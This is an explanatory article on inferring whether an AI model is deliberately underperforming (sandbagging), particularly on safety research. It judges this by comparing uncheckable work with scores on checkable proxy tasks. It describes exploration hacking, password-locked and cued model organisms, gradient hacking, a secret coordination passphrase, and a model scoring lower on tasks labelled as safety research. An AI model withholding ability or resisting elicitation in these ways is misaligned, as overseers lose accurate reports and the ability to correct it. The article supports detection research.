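# Inferring withheld ability from performance on checkable tasks

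## What does it mean to infer withheld ability from checkable tasks?

Inferring withheld ability from checkable tasks is a way of judging whether an AI model is doing its best on work that nobody can reliably grade. Suppose a laboratory asks a language model that solves hard mathematics and programming problems to review research proposals. Its reviews seem mediocre. They summarise each proposal accurately, but the worries they raise would fit almost any study. Reviewing may be harder for the model than mathematics, or the model may be capable of much better reviews than it is writing. Reading the reviews will not settle which is true, because research proposals have no answer key and the experts who might grade the reviews disagree about which proposals are good. The mathematics and programming scores are firmer evidence of what the model can do, so evaluators use them to judge whether it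 should be able to review proposals better than it does.

The question matters most for AI safety research. A leading plan for aligning very advanced AI (making it pursue the goals its developers intend) is to have AI agents do a growing share of the alignment research (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*). Much of that research consists of judgements like those in a proposal review. If the agents could do this research well but did it badly, the people relying on them might notice only slow progress.

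### Terms

A *checkable task* is one whose success the evaluator can establish, even if they couldn't perform the task themselves. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, gives the example of a computer whose owner does not know how to hack it, and on which only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear. An owner who sees the banana knows that the hack worked, even if they don't know how. Carlsmith's evaluator can also be many people who spend a long time on an expensive check with help from other AI systems, so a task that nobody can check this year may become checkable later.

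An *uncheckable task* is one on which the evaluator cannot reliably tell good work from work that only looks good. This happens when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it is on many tasks in alignment research. Vague criteria alone do not make a task uncheckable. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, people easily see whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use.

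Some tasks are easier to check than others. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and anyone can see whether the number improved. In ordinary experimental science, experts argue over interpretation, but new data constrain the argument. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the future, the main way to test a claim is to think and argue about it. Reviewing a proposal is close to conceptual research, at least until somebody runs the experiment.

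A *proxy task* is a checkable task that the evaluator chooses because it seems to need the same abilities as an uncheckable one. For example, Bowkis and colleagues pair the uncheckable task of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly with the checkable task of predicting the outcomes of existing honesty tests. They discuss this pairing for training, but it can also be used for measurement. Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research gives one reason to expect that useful proxies exist. He defines it by the methods available for evaluating it, not by the skills it requires, so checkable and uncheckable tasks can involve the same sort of thinking. Einstein's work on relativity, for instance, was a great conceptual advance that physicists could test with mathematics and observation.

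A model's *capability profile* is the pattern of its performance across tasks. The *shortfall* is how far the model's performance on an uncheckable task lies below what the proxy tasks predict. *Withholding*, which researchers usually call sandbagging, means performing below one's ability on purpose. It is one possible cause of a shortfall.

### Where the idea came from

Carlsmith's 2023 post distinguished tasks on which training can make a model use its full ability from tasks on which it cannot. Training pushes a model towards outputs that score well, so developers need a way to score them. For checkable tasks, he put forward, without endorsing it, the hypothesis that existing techniques can nearly always bring out an ability the model has. For uncheckable tasks, developers have no reliable score. He imagined a misaligned model that could produce many excellent ideas for alignment research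 but would withhold them because its goals conflict with its developers'. If the developers cannot tell which ideas would work, they can reward only the ideas that look good to them, and the model can earn that reward without producing its best ones.

That leaves developers looking for indirect evidence. In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt briefly suggested something close to the present method. He proposed looking for anomalously low performance, particularly on tasks where a model might want to withhold ability, by comparing either similar tasks or a series of models. If scores first rise and then fall as models get larger, that could be a sign of withholding. Greenblatt adds that better ways of predicting what a model can do at full effort would help a lot. Without such a prediction, it is unclear which scores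 count as anomalously low.

### The four steps

Set out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. The model's scores on the proxy tasks show that it has at least a certain level of ability.
2. The uncheckable task draws on that same ability.
3. The model's work on the uncheckable task falls short of what that ability predicts.
4. No innocent cause explains the shortfall.

If all four hold, withholding is the remaining explanation. An evaluator might find that the reviewing model predicts the results of unpublished experiments better than most specialists. Predicting a result and spotting a weak design both seem to require understanding what an experiment can show. Yet the model's reviews read like a beginner's, and better instructions, more time and worked examples have not improved them.

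A high score on the proxy tasks overstates ability if the model saw the answers during training or found a way to cheat the test. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time when given coding tasks with no possible solution. A low proxy score can also mislead, because it sets only a lower bound on ability. If a model withheld ability on the proxy tasks too, its scores would be consistent and show no shortfall.

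The claim of shared ability is harder to defend. It is a claim about transfer, the degree to which ability on one task predicts ability on another. The natural test would be to score many models on both tasks, but nobody has scores for an uncheckable task. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training, where developers cannot directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on that task.

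Finding the shortfall is also difficult, because somebody has to judge the uncheckable work, and such judgements are by definition unreliable. The reviews may be better than they look. An evaluator can also exclude only the innocent causes of a shortfall that they think of.

These doubts compound. If an evaluator thinks each step is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). That may be enough to justify a closer look at the model, but it is well short of a finding.

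Carlsmith describes how developers could learn what models do on tasks that people cannot evaluate. They could train a model on physics problems of difficulty level one, check whether it also does well at level two, and treat the result as evidence about level three. He warns that this does not work on models that systematically manipulate the evidence. The four-step inference makes the same sort of prediction but treats its failure as a sign of manipulation. This is reasonable only if the prediction is reliable enough that a miss is more likely to reflect the model's conduct than a bad forecast, and nobody has shown that for research judgement.

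### Hiding an ability and failing to develop one

*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), by Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, distinguishes two ways a model can deliberately underperform. The model may hide an ability it already has by doing worse at a task than it could, or it may avoid learning an ability that its developers are trying to teach it.

A model can avoid acquiring an ability during reinforcement learning because training strengthens whatever earns a high reward, and it cannot strengthen an approach that the model never tries. Stastny and Shlegeris describe a model facing ten plausible approaches to a problem without knowing which is best. If it picks one arbitrarily and always follows it, training cannot reinforce a better one, and the model cannot discover one either. Unlike a model that hides an ability, a model that never acquired it cannot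 use it later, including against its developers.

The four-step inference applies only to abilities the model already has but is hiding. It takes the ability shown on the proxy tasks as evidence that the model could do better now. But a model that never learned to judge proposals can have the same profile of strong mathematics and weak reviews. For that model, the assumption of shared ability is false, because reviewing needs a skill that the proxy tasks don't exercise. The scores would be the same whether the model deliberately avoided learning that skill or was never properly taught it.

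This is awkward because Stastny and Shlegeris put AI safety research among the abilities that a model might fail to develop. They worry about hidden abilities mainly in tests for dangerous capabilities and in the use of one AI model to monitor another. This division is probably too simple for a task like reviewing. A good reviewer notices when a study lacks a control group or has too few subjects. A model can show on checkable problems that it notices such flaws, so missing them in a review is some evidence that it is withholding ability. A good reviewer also has a sense of which questions are worth asking. Few checkable tasks require that sense, so they provide very little basis for inferring that a model is withholding it.

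Stastny and Shlegeris are not very worried about models deliberately failing to learn, because a model that does not yet know which actions earn a high reward will find it hard to avoid taking them by accident. They are more pessimistic about detection, and doubt that developers will obtain conclusive evidence that a model is withholding ability or be able to do much with that evidence.

### Why safety research, and why honest error comes first

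Stastny and Shlegeris use "misaligned model" to mean one that appears aligned during training but eventually takes harmful actions in pursuit of long-term power. Good safety research might expose such a model's goals or lead developers to remove them, whereas poor safety research could let those goals survive in later models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) bases its tests on a scenario in which an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company sabotages safety, security and alignment research, and so raises the risk from both current and future models. The tests vary whether the research concerns the model under test or a different one, and whether its purpose is safety or something more general, so that evaluators can see which of these features changes the model's behaviour.

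A model might withhold ability on a test for dangerous capabilities so that its developers do not restrict its use or refuse to release it, but it would have no comparable reason to do badly on ordinary programming. A suspected motive can therefore be used to predict which tasks a model would do badly on. Weak performance on every kind of uncheckable work, including literary criticism, suggests a general lack of skill, while weakness only in safety research is more suspicious.

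Doing worse at safety research than at programming makes a model only somewhat more suspicious, because a model with no hidden goals could easily show much the same gap through honest error. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that no model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and still expect AI-generated alignment research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Models trained on human approval learn the flaws in human judgement, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Research on making models more capable suffers less from this, since developers can train a model, measure it and adjust. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a model to find out whether it does harm, so they rely on indirect signs and argue about what the signs mean. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few examples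 of good work to learn from.

Honest error is also more common than deliberate underperformance. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. An evaluator who finds a shortfall should therefore presume honest error and ask what evidence would overturn that presumption.

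One way to get such evidence is to keep the task the same and change only its label. Greenblatt proposed presenting safety research as capabilities research, or the reverse, and checking for a large change in performance. OpenAI ran such a test on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and published the results in November 2026. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the paired coding tasks used technically identical code and differed only in names, comments and documentation. According to the OpenAI post quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden scoring list when the task looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like capabilities research.

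The tasks matched, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap. The score under the capabilities label shows that the model could do more than it did under the safety label. The scoring list made both versions checkable, an advantage that evaluators of proposal reviews lack. But the result does not establish a strategic motive. OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is excessive caution, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. IT之家 reports that OpenAI searched the model's written reasoning on a large scale and found no evidence that it was trying to conceal its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research. However, the company could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

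## Does a checkable task reveal a model's full ability?

The first step of the inference is to treat a model's scores on proxy tasks as evidence of what it can do. Those scores would be a good measure of ability if developers could always get a model to perform as well as it can on a task they can check. Carlsmith (2023) hypothesizes that they nearly always can.

### Carlsmith's hypothesis

The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis applies to machine-learning models that are not wildly superhuman. It holds that, with rare exceptions, if such a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, they can get it to do the task with existing training techniques. Carlsmith's main example of such a technique is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task. He applies the hypothesis to the hacking case, which he borrowed from the researcher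 Carl Shulman. Suppose the model can hack the computer but is strongly averse to making the blue banana appear. According to the hypothesis, its developers could probably train it to make the banana appear anyway.

A weaker version covers only tasks that people can already perform. There are fewer of these tasks, but developers can also show the model how to do them, which is impossible for a hack that nobody knows how to carry out.

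Carlsmith is unsure whether the stronger version is true. In its favour, the model already has the knowledge, and training may be hard to resist. Shulman contrasts a model in training with a communist spy on the Manhattan Project, who could do useful physics to keep his job and still pass on secrets. Training acts on a model roughly as if the spy's nervous system had been wired to his supervisors' praise, so that every accidental bit of help changed his brain and made him more helpful.

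One objection to the hypothesis is that a model that shows its developers only failed hacks gives them no success to reward. The model might still think hiding its ability is too risky, because developers who know how to perform the task can train it on correct examples and may change its goals in the process. But in that case, as Carlsmith notes, the model's uncertainty about what the developers know protects them, rather than the power of training.

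One reader of his post suggested a likely exception. A misaligned model might have a secret passphrase for coordinating with other copies of itself. Producing the phrase is a checkable task, because developers could try a candidate phrase on another copy. But if the model makes the phrase extremely improbable in its own output, the phrase will never come up during training.

### What "capable" means

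Another reader objected that the hypothesis might be empty. Researchers had so far counted a model as capable of a task if a little fine-tuning could make it do the task. On that definition, the hypothesis means only that developers can train a model to do what they can train it to do.

A reply in the same discussion proposed a definition that avoids this. A model is capable of a task if it would start doing the task after fine-tuning on at most about 1,000 demonstrations by people who know how to do it. The demonstrations can be hypothetical. Developers who can check a hack but not perform one do not have those demonstrations, so whether they can get the model to hack remains open. A model that might be able to interfere with its own training is instead counted as capable of a task if it would do the task when that served its goals. In both cases, developers "can get it" to do the task if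 they could succeed with a large budget, such as 1 percent of the cost of the model's original training.

A laboratory can't spend 1 percent of its training budget on elicitation, which means prompting or training intended to bring out a model's best performance, for each of a thousand abilities. According to the discussion, cheaper attempts will often fail for reasons unrelated to withholding. Elicitation is therefore uneven across tasks, and an evaluator who runs thirty proxy tasks with little effort on each should expect a few low scores from poor elicitation alone.

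*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A reasonable prompt does not supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

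Scores obtained after training raise a further difficulty, because training can teach a model new abilities as well as elicit existing ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a range of cases, from those where training makes answers the model already favours more reliable to those where the model needs new information, new tools or a different way of learning. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports a growing consensus that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce solutions it could already reach more often. If that is right, a gain from reinforcement learning is usually evidence, though not proof, that the model already had the ability. Stastny and Shlegeris warn that efforts to overcome withholding could accidentally teach a model something it did not know.

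### How training brings out ability

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A model that withholds ability has to do so on every attempt. If one attempt succeeds by accident, the algorithm strengthens whatever produced it, and the next round is likely to contain more successes. Developers can make accidental successes more common by adding randomness to the model's choices, which helps most when good answers resemble bad ones.

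Demonstrations work more directly. The developers collect examples of good work and train the model to reproduce them. The training does not depend on the model's own attempts, so the model gains nothing by refusing to make good ones. Stastny and Shlegeris argue that this guarantees performance up to a limit:

elicited performance = min(level of the demonstrations, model's ability to imitate them)

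Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the chess moves of grandmasters. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, its ability before the training was probably below that level too. But if it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it might have been capable of far better play all along, because imitating the examples only required playing at grandmaster level.

The conclusion in the first case is only probable, because a model may do badly at copying people and well when working in its own way. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, which call the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent that copied the humans would lose any benefit from those extra calls. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that copying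 another AI model, by fine-tuning on its written reasoning, can also reduce capability, though this was measured mainly on one set of questions, GPQA Diamond.

A withholding model might also learn to tell the demonstrations from its own writing. It could then imitate them faithfully during training and hold back again when it writes the whole answer itself. One remedy mentioned in the Redwood post is to insert human passages into the model's text at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict which parts are human.

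A model might try to resist training on demonstrations by steering how the training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would find this hard, based on developers' attempts to build tamper-resistant models, which are trained to withstand later fine-tuning. In one leading method, the developers control the whole training process, yet several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning undo the resistance. A model trying to protect itself would have less control than those developers. This is reassuring for fine-tuning on demonstrations, but the argument does not carry over to reinforcement learning, and better tamper-resistance methods would weaken it.

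### Exploration hacking

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, which creates a weakness that training on demonstrations avoids. The model can avoid high-reward actions so that training cannot reinforce them, a strategy called *exploration hacking*. Stastny and Shlegeris imagine a model that discovered an unknown security flaw in Linux while reading code during its early training. Its developers now reward it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model saves the flaw for later and never mentions it, the developers cannot reward it for using the flaw.

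They think the strategy is easiest when the model already knows which actions would earn a high reward, and when those actions differ so much from low-reward ones that the model will not take them by chance, even if the developers add randomness. The Linux flaw meets both conditions. When high-reward and low-reward actions are similar, the model may drift from one to the other.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, shows why consistency helps the model. GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.125. The successful attempt is 0.875 above it and becomes more likely, while the others become less likely. If all eight earn 0, or all eight earn 1, every difference is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

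How much a single slip undermines a model's withholding depends on how broadly training on that slip changes the model's behavior. Greenblatt describes a possible cascade in which training on one good attempt makes the model withhold less in general, so it produces more good attempts, and training on those reduces withholding further. A model would then have to be extremely reliable to keep withholding. He regards the evidence as mixed, partly because of experiments he and his colleagues had run on models with hidden abilities.

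### Experiments on models trained to hold back

In those experiments, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained *password-locked models* to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure each model's score with the password.

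On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

The method did less well on critiques, in which the model explained what was wrong with a piece of code. This is the task most like reviewing a research proposal, and even after training on high-quality demonstrations, the model scored well below its score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is likely due to a difference in training methods. They had used reinforcement learning to produce the ability they then hid, and on this task reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning on reference critiques. Weak demonstrations were also generally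 less effective. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a less capable model, did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password.

Without demonstrations, the results of reinforcement learning depended on the model's initial performance. Training recovered most of the lost performance on code and critiques when the locked behaviour was good enough to produce some successes. On mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely found a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce.

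Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a similar test with an encouraging result. The researchers wanted to know whether they could produce a model that would keep withholding its abilities after safety training. They trained a model to hide dangerous abilities during evaluations, and it scored 36.1 percent of its normal performance. After safety training that teaches a model not to hold back on such evaluations, it scored 95.6 percent of normal.

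Neither experiment involved a model that planned its resistance to training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models closer to that case. They trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available reasoning model, to follow particular strategies for doing badly, and then used GRPO to try to recover its ability. Researchers call this kind of model a *model organism*, meaning one they deliberately give a behaviour so that they can test methods against a known truth.

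Instructing a model to underperform made it only weakly resistant to training. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, a model that was only told to underperform returned to normal performance within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500.

How much reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy depended more on the model's strategy than on how reliably it followed that strategy. On four-option biology questions, one model tried to choose any wrong answer and did so about 95 percent of the time. Training raised its accuracy from 25 percent, which is chance level, to over 50 percent. Another model always tried to choose the shortest option and succeeded only about 80 percent of the time, yet its accuracy did not rise. A fixed rule makes the attempts in a group similar, so the algorithm has few differences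 to learn from.

The models most relevant to an evaluator held back only in certain situations. Jang and colleagues trained one to write faulty programs whenever the code loaded Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. It passed about 65 percent of test cases without that cue and about 20 percent with it. The strongly trained version resisted reinforcement learning on the cued tasks and kept its normal performance elsewhere, while a more lightly trained version recovered. A second model could search for information to answer biology questions, but used vague search terms when a tag marked the question as an evaluation. During training it became more accurate on the untagged questions and less accurate on the tagged ones, even though the researchers rewarded accuracy on both.

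Fine-tuning on good demonstrations quickly reversed all of this. Ten steps raised the biology model's accuracy on tagged questions from 80 to 98 percent. The programming model recovered after about 100 steps of training on filtered solutions from a smaller model. The researchers describe this as a sanity check, because good demonstrations may not exist for the tasks that matter most.

These results show that reinforcement learning can fail to reveal an ability even when the task has a good checker, but not that models will resist training without being taught to. Jang and colleagues looked for early signs of this by placing information about training in files that 12 leading models could find while answering virology questions. An AI judge classified 23.3 percent of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained full information, including a strategy, and 17.9 percent when they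 contained the least. The rate was lower when the researchers put minimal information in the prompt instead. Many models reasoned about their training but did not act on it. The named models include Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, so the rates may not hold for current models.

### What high and low scores show

A high proxy score shows that a model can do at least that well, and perhaps much better, but this lower bound is only as reliable as the checker. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* examined 239 correct answers by small mathematics models to problems from the AIME, a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and judged that 96.7 percent were reached through faulty reasoning. Such a score is evidence that the models can find answers, but much weaker evidence that they can reason about mathematics, which is the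 ability an evaluator would want to carry over to proposal reviews.

A low score alone shows little about what a model can do. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied three small models that they had prompted or trained to underperform. The models' early layers represented the intention to underperform along a single direction in their internal activity, and a later layer used this signal before the models settled on an answer. When the researchers replaced the signal, at a single layer between these stages, with the value it has when a model answers honestly, the models' full ability returned.

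A low score is better evidence that a model lacks an ability after a serious attempt to raise the score. If an evaluator fine-tunes the model on plenty of expert solutions and it still does badly on similar problems, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the ability. Evaluators can often do this kind of training on proxy tasks because experts can write or verify the solutions, whereas nobody can be sure which proposal reviews are worth imitating.

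If a model also withholds ability on the proxy tasks, this can hide a real shortfall. Inflated proxy scores can make an honest model look as though it is withholding ability.

According to the Redwood Research post on elicitation, a model that withholds ability on more tasks makes the pattern harder to notice but gives developers more chances to train it away. Programming and mathematics scores are therefore likely to be closer to a model's full ability than scores on an obscure proxy task, because developers work hardest to improve performance in those areas and can check it easily and reliably.

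## How can work that nobody can check be compared with a score?

An evaluator looking for a shortfall might know that the model solves 95 percent of the statistics problems in a set, but have no such score for its proposal reviews. The evaluator can still get information from the reviews by asking experts to rank them blind, paying for an expensive check of a few, testing whether the model's statements are consistent with each other, looking for signs of effort, or verifying the small parts of a review that have right answers.

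Suppose researchers propose a detector that flags lies in AI models' answers. They expect it to catch 90 percent of lies and to flag 5 percent of honest answers by mistake, and they plan to use it on a model that lies in about 1 answer in 100. The model under evaluation reviews the proposal. It praises the design, warns that the detector may miss new kinds of lies, recommends funding, and remarks that about nine in ten flagged answers will be lies.

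### Blind ranking by experts

For a blind ranking, the evaluator mixes the model's reviews with reviews by human specialists, removes the names and asks experts to rank the reviews. If the same specialists also take the statistics test, the evaluator can compare the model's position among them on the two tasks. A model that beats 90 percent of the specialists at statistics but only 30 percent of them at reviewing has a gap of 60 percentile points.

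The ranking measures how good the reviews seem to experts, who can share a mistake and who also disagree with each other. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compared the scores that language models and experts gave to grant proposals, using a correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models averaged 0.22. The best model, working only from titles and summaries, reached 0.33, which was 56 percent of the correlation between human reviewers. The human correlation was therefore about 0.6, so a reviewer as good as the experts would also reach only about 0.6 when compared with one of them.

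AI reviews can do well in such comparisons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human review for 48.6 percent of papers. The 95 percent confidence interval, based on 109 judgements, was 38.7 to 58.5 percent.

Experts might well rank the review of the lie detector near the middle. It reads smoothly and raises a sensible worry, and a busy expert may not check the remark about nine in ten.

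### When the same work has a test score and an expert verdict

Programming is one of the few fields where expert judgement and an automatic score can be compared on the same piece of work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to resolve 18 real programming issues from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). METR scored the agent's code with tests that the original human developers had written and the agent could not see. The code passed on 38 percent of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

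METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without substantial further work, including the four that had passed every test. Those four would have needed about 26 minutes of repairs on average, roughly a third of the time the original developers took to complete such tasks from scratch.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had the patches (proposed code changes) reviewed by four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, instead of its own staff. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of these. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI.

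METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68 percent to adjust for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would therefore score 50 percent. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

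Nothing in either study suggests the models were holding back. Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. Each had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. An evaluator who compares a test score with an expert verdict should therefore expect the verdict to be lower. It is more useful to compare the gap between them with the usual gap for similar models, measured by the same experts. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 24 points is not a safe estimate of the usual gap for current models.

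The test score has errors of its own. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, which would inflate their scores. OpenAI also warns that tests taken from real projects can lower scores by rejecting solutions that work, because developers wrote the tests to validate one specific change. Wrong rejections seem to have mattered little in METR's follow-up. Maintainers examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue.

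### A costly or delayed check of a few items

An evaluator could also fund the proposed study and see whether the lie detector works. The proposal would then be judged by its result instead of by opinion, but this is slow and expensive. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research whose results are already known. If a project finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end, the model cannot have learned the result in training. Evaluators could give the model the notes and code from the middle of such a project and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do.

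In the example, the evaluator would look for an older lie-detector proposal whose results came out after the cutoff, and the model would review the proposal as it stood before the experiment. If the published detector failed on new kinds of lies, the model's warning was justified. But the result does not show whether the review overlooked a better design. Good proposals also sometimes fail and bad ones occasionally succeed, so a few outcomes are weak evidence of a reviewer's judgement. If 5 of 10 predictions come true, the reviewer's long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

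The available outcomes are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly run the studies that somebody agreed to fund. If a model recommends rejecting a proposal and the funder follows its advice, nobody finds out whether the study would have worked. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the same problem in criminal justice, where a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime cannot be tested if the suspect is in jail.

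Evaluators should choose the items to check at random, since a model that could recognise them might make an effort only on those.

### Consistency across related questions

Even when nobody knows the right answer, two answers can contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues turned this into a general test. The evaluator finds questions x₁, x₂, … that stand in some relation P, chosen so that the true answers must stand in a relation Q. A consistent model f then satisfies

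P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one forecast is wrong, though the contradiction does not show which.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports contradictions even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns does not change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. The language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were much less consistent. Some of their forecasts had sporting records getting worse in later years, which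 is impossible.

The evaluator can test the reviewing model in the same way. In separate conversations, they ask how likely the detector is to work on every kind of lie in the study and how likely it is to work on invented citations, which are one of those kinds. If the model answers 40 percent for every kind and 30 percent for invented citations, anyone can see the mistake without knowing how lie detectors work.

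Agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence than contradiction. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, placed a neutral sentence before each question and measured how much the model's answers changed. Stable answers were more often correct, but the size of the difference depended on the subject. A randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 percent of the time for arithmetic word problems, but only about 60 percent of the time for high-school statistics. If stability were useless, the figure would be 50 percent.

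A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on rephrased and otherwise altered versions of financial questions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60 percent scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1, and in 77.7 percent of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Asking a second model does not solve the problem, because the two models shared these consistent errors about 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A reviewer that misunderstands lie detectors could therefore pass every consistency test.

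### Consistency as a sign of withholding

These methods look for errors, and an error can be honest. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues adapted the idea to look for withholding in *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026). Their method, Cross-Context Consistency or C³, asks the same question in several ways and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, computes the distances between the lists and averages them. It needs no access to the model's internal workings and no examples of withholding to learn from. (Wu and colleagues use almost the same name for their measure of correctness.)

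C³ is based on the idea that real confusion produces more consistent mistakes than pretended confusion. The summary for general readers compares a withholding model to an employee who underperforms to avoid extra work. A colleague who is really struggling makes the same mistakes each time, but the employee who is pretending has to decide each time where to hold back, and those decisions are inconsistent when the same task returns in a different form.

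How far this holds is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues did not ask their models to underperform, yet 40 percent of the wrong answers fell below their consistency threshold. They compared the answers themselves, whereas C³ compares meanings, so their result does not refute C³. It does suggest that honest mistakes are often inconsistent. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that withholds by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the shortest option, may be very consistent.

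C³ has nevertheless had some success on models that researchers prompted or trained to withhold. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the same team reports that C³ caught 67 percent of withholding cases while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest ones. A rival method, a classifier trained on deceptive and honest text, caught 89 percent when the two kinds of text came from different models but only 2 percent when they came from the same one, because it had learned to recognise the models. The team concludes that the signal is real but that the problem remains open.

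To apply this idea to reviews, the evaluator would submit several rewordings of the lie-detector proposal. If the model calculates the share of false alarms correctly in two reviews and incorrectly in three, the correct ones show that it can do the calculation. Variation alone is weaker evidence, because an honest model's reviews would also vary, and the evaluator would need to know by how much.

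### Signs of effort

Evaluators can often see what a model did as well as what it wrote. An agent's log shows which files it opened, which tests it ran and how long it worked, and its written reasoning may show which alternatives it considered. Suppose the model usually writes a short program to check its answers to statistics problems, but during the proposal review it runs nothing and opens none of the cited papers. The evaluator can count the programs run and the papers opened without judging how good the review is.

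Effort and quality are only loosely related. In METR's 2025 study, important parts of the code lacked adequate tests in 91 percent of the submissions that failed the developers' tests and in all four that passed. The sample is tiny, but knowing whether the agent had tested its work properly did not help predict whether the work functioned.

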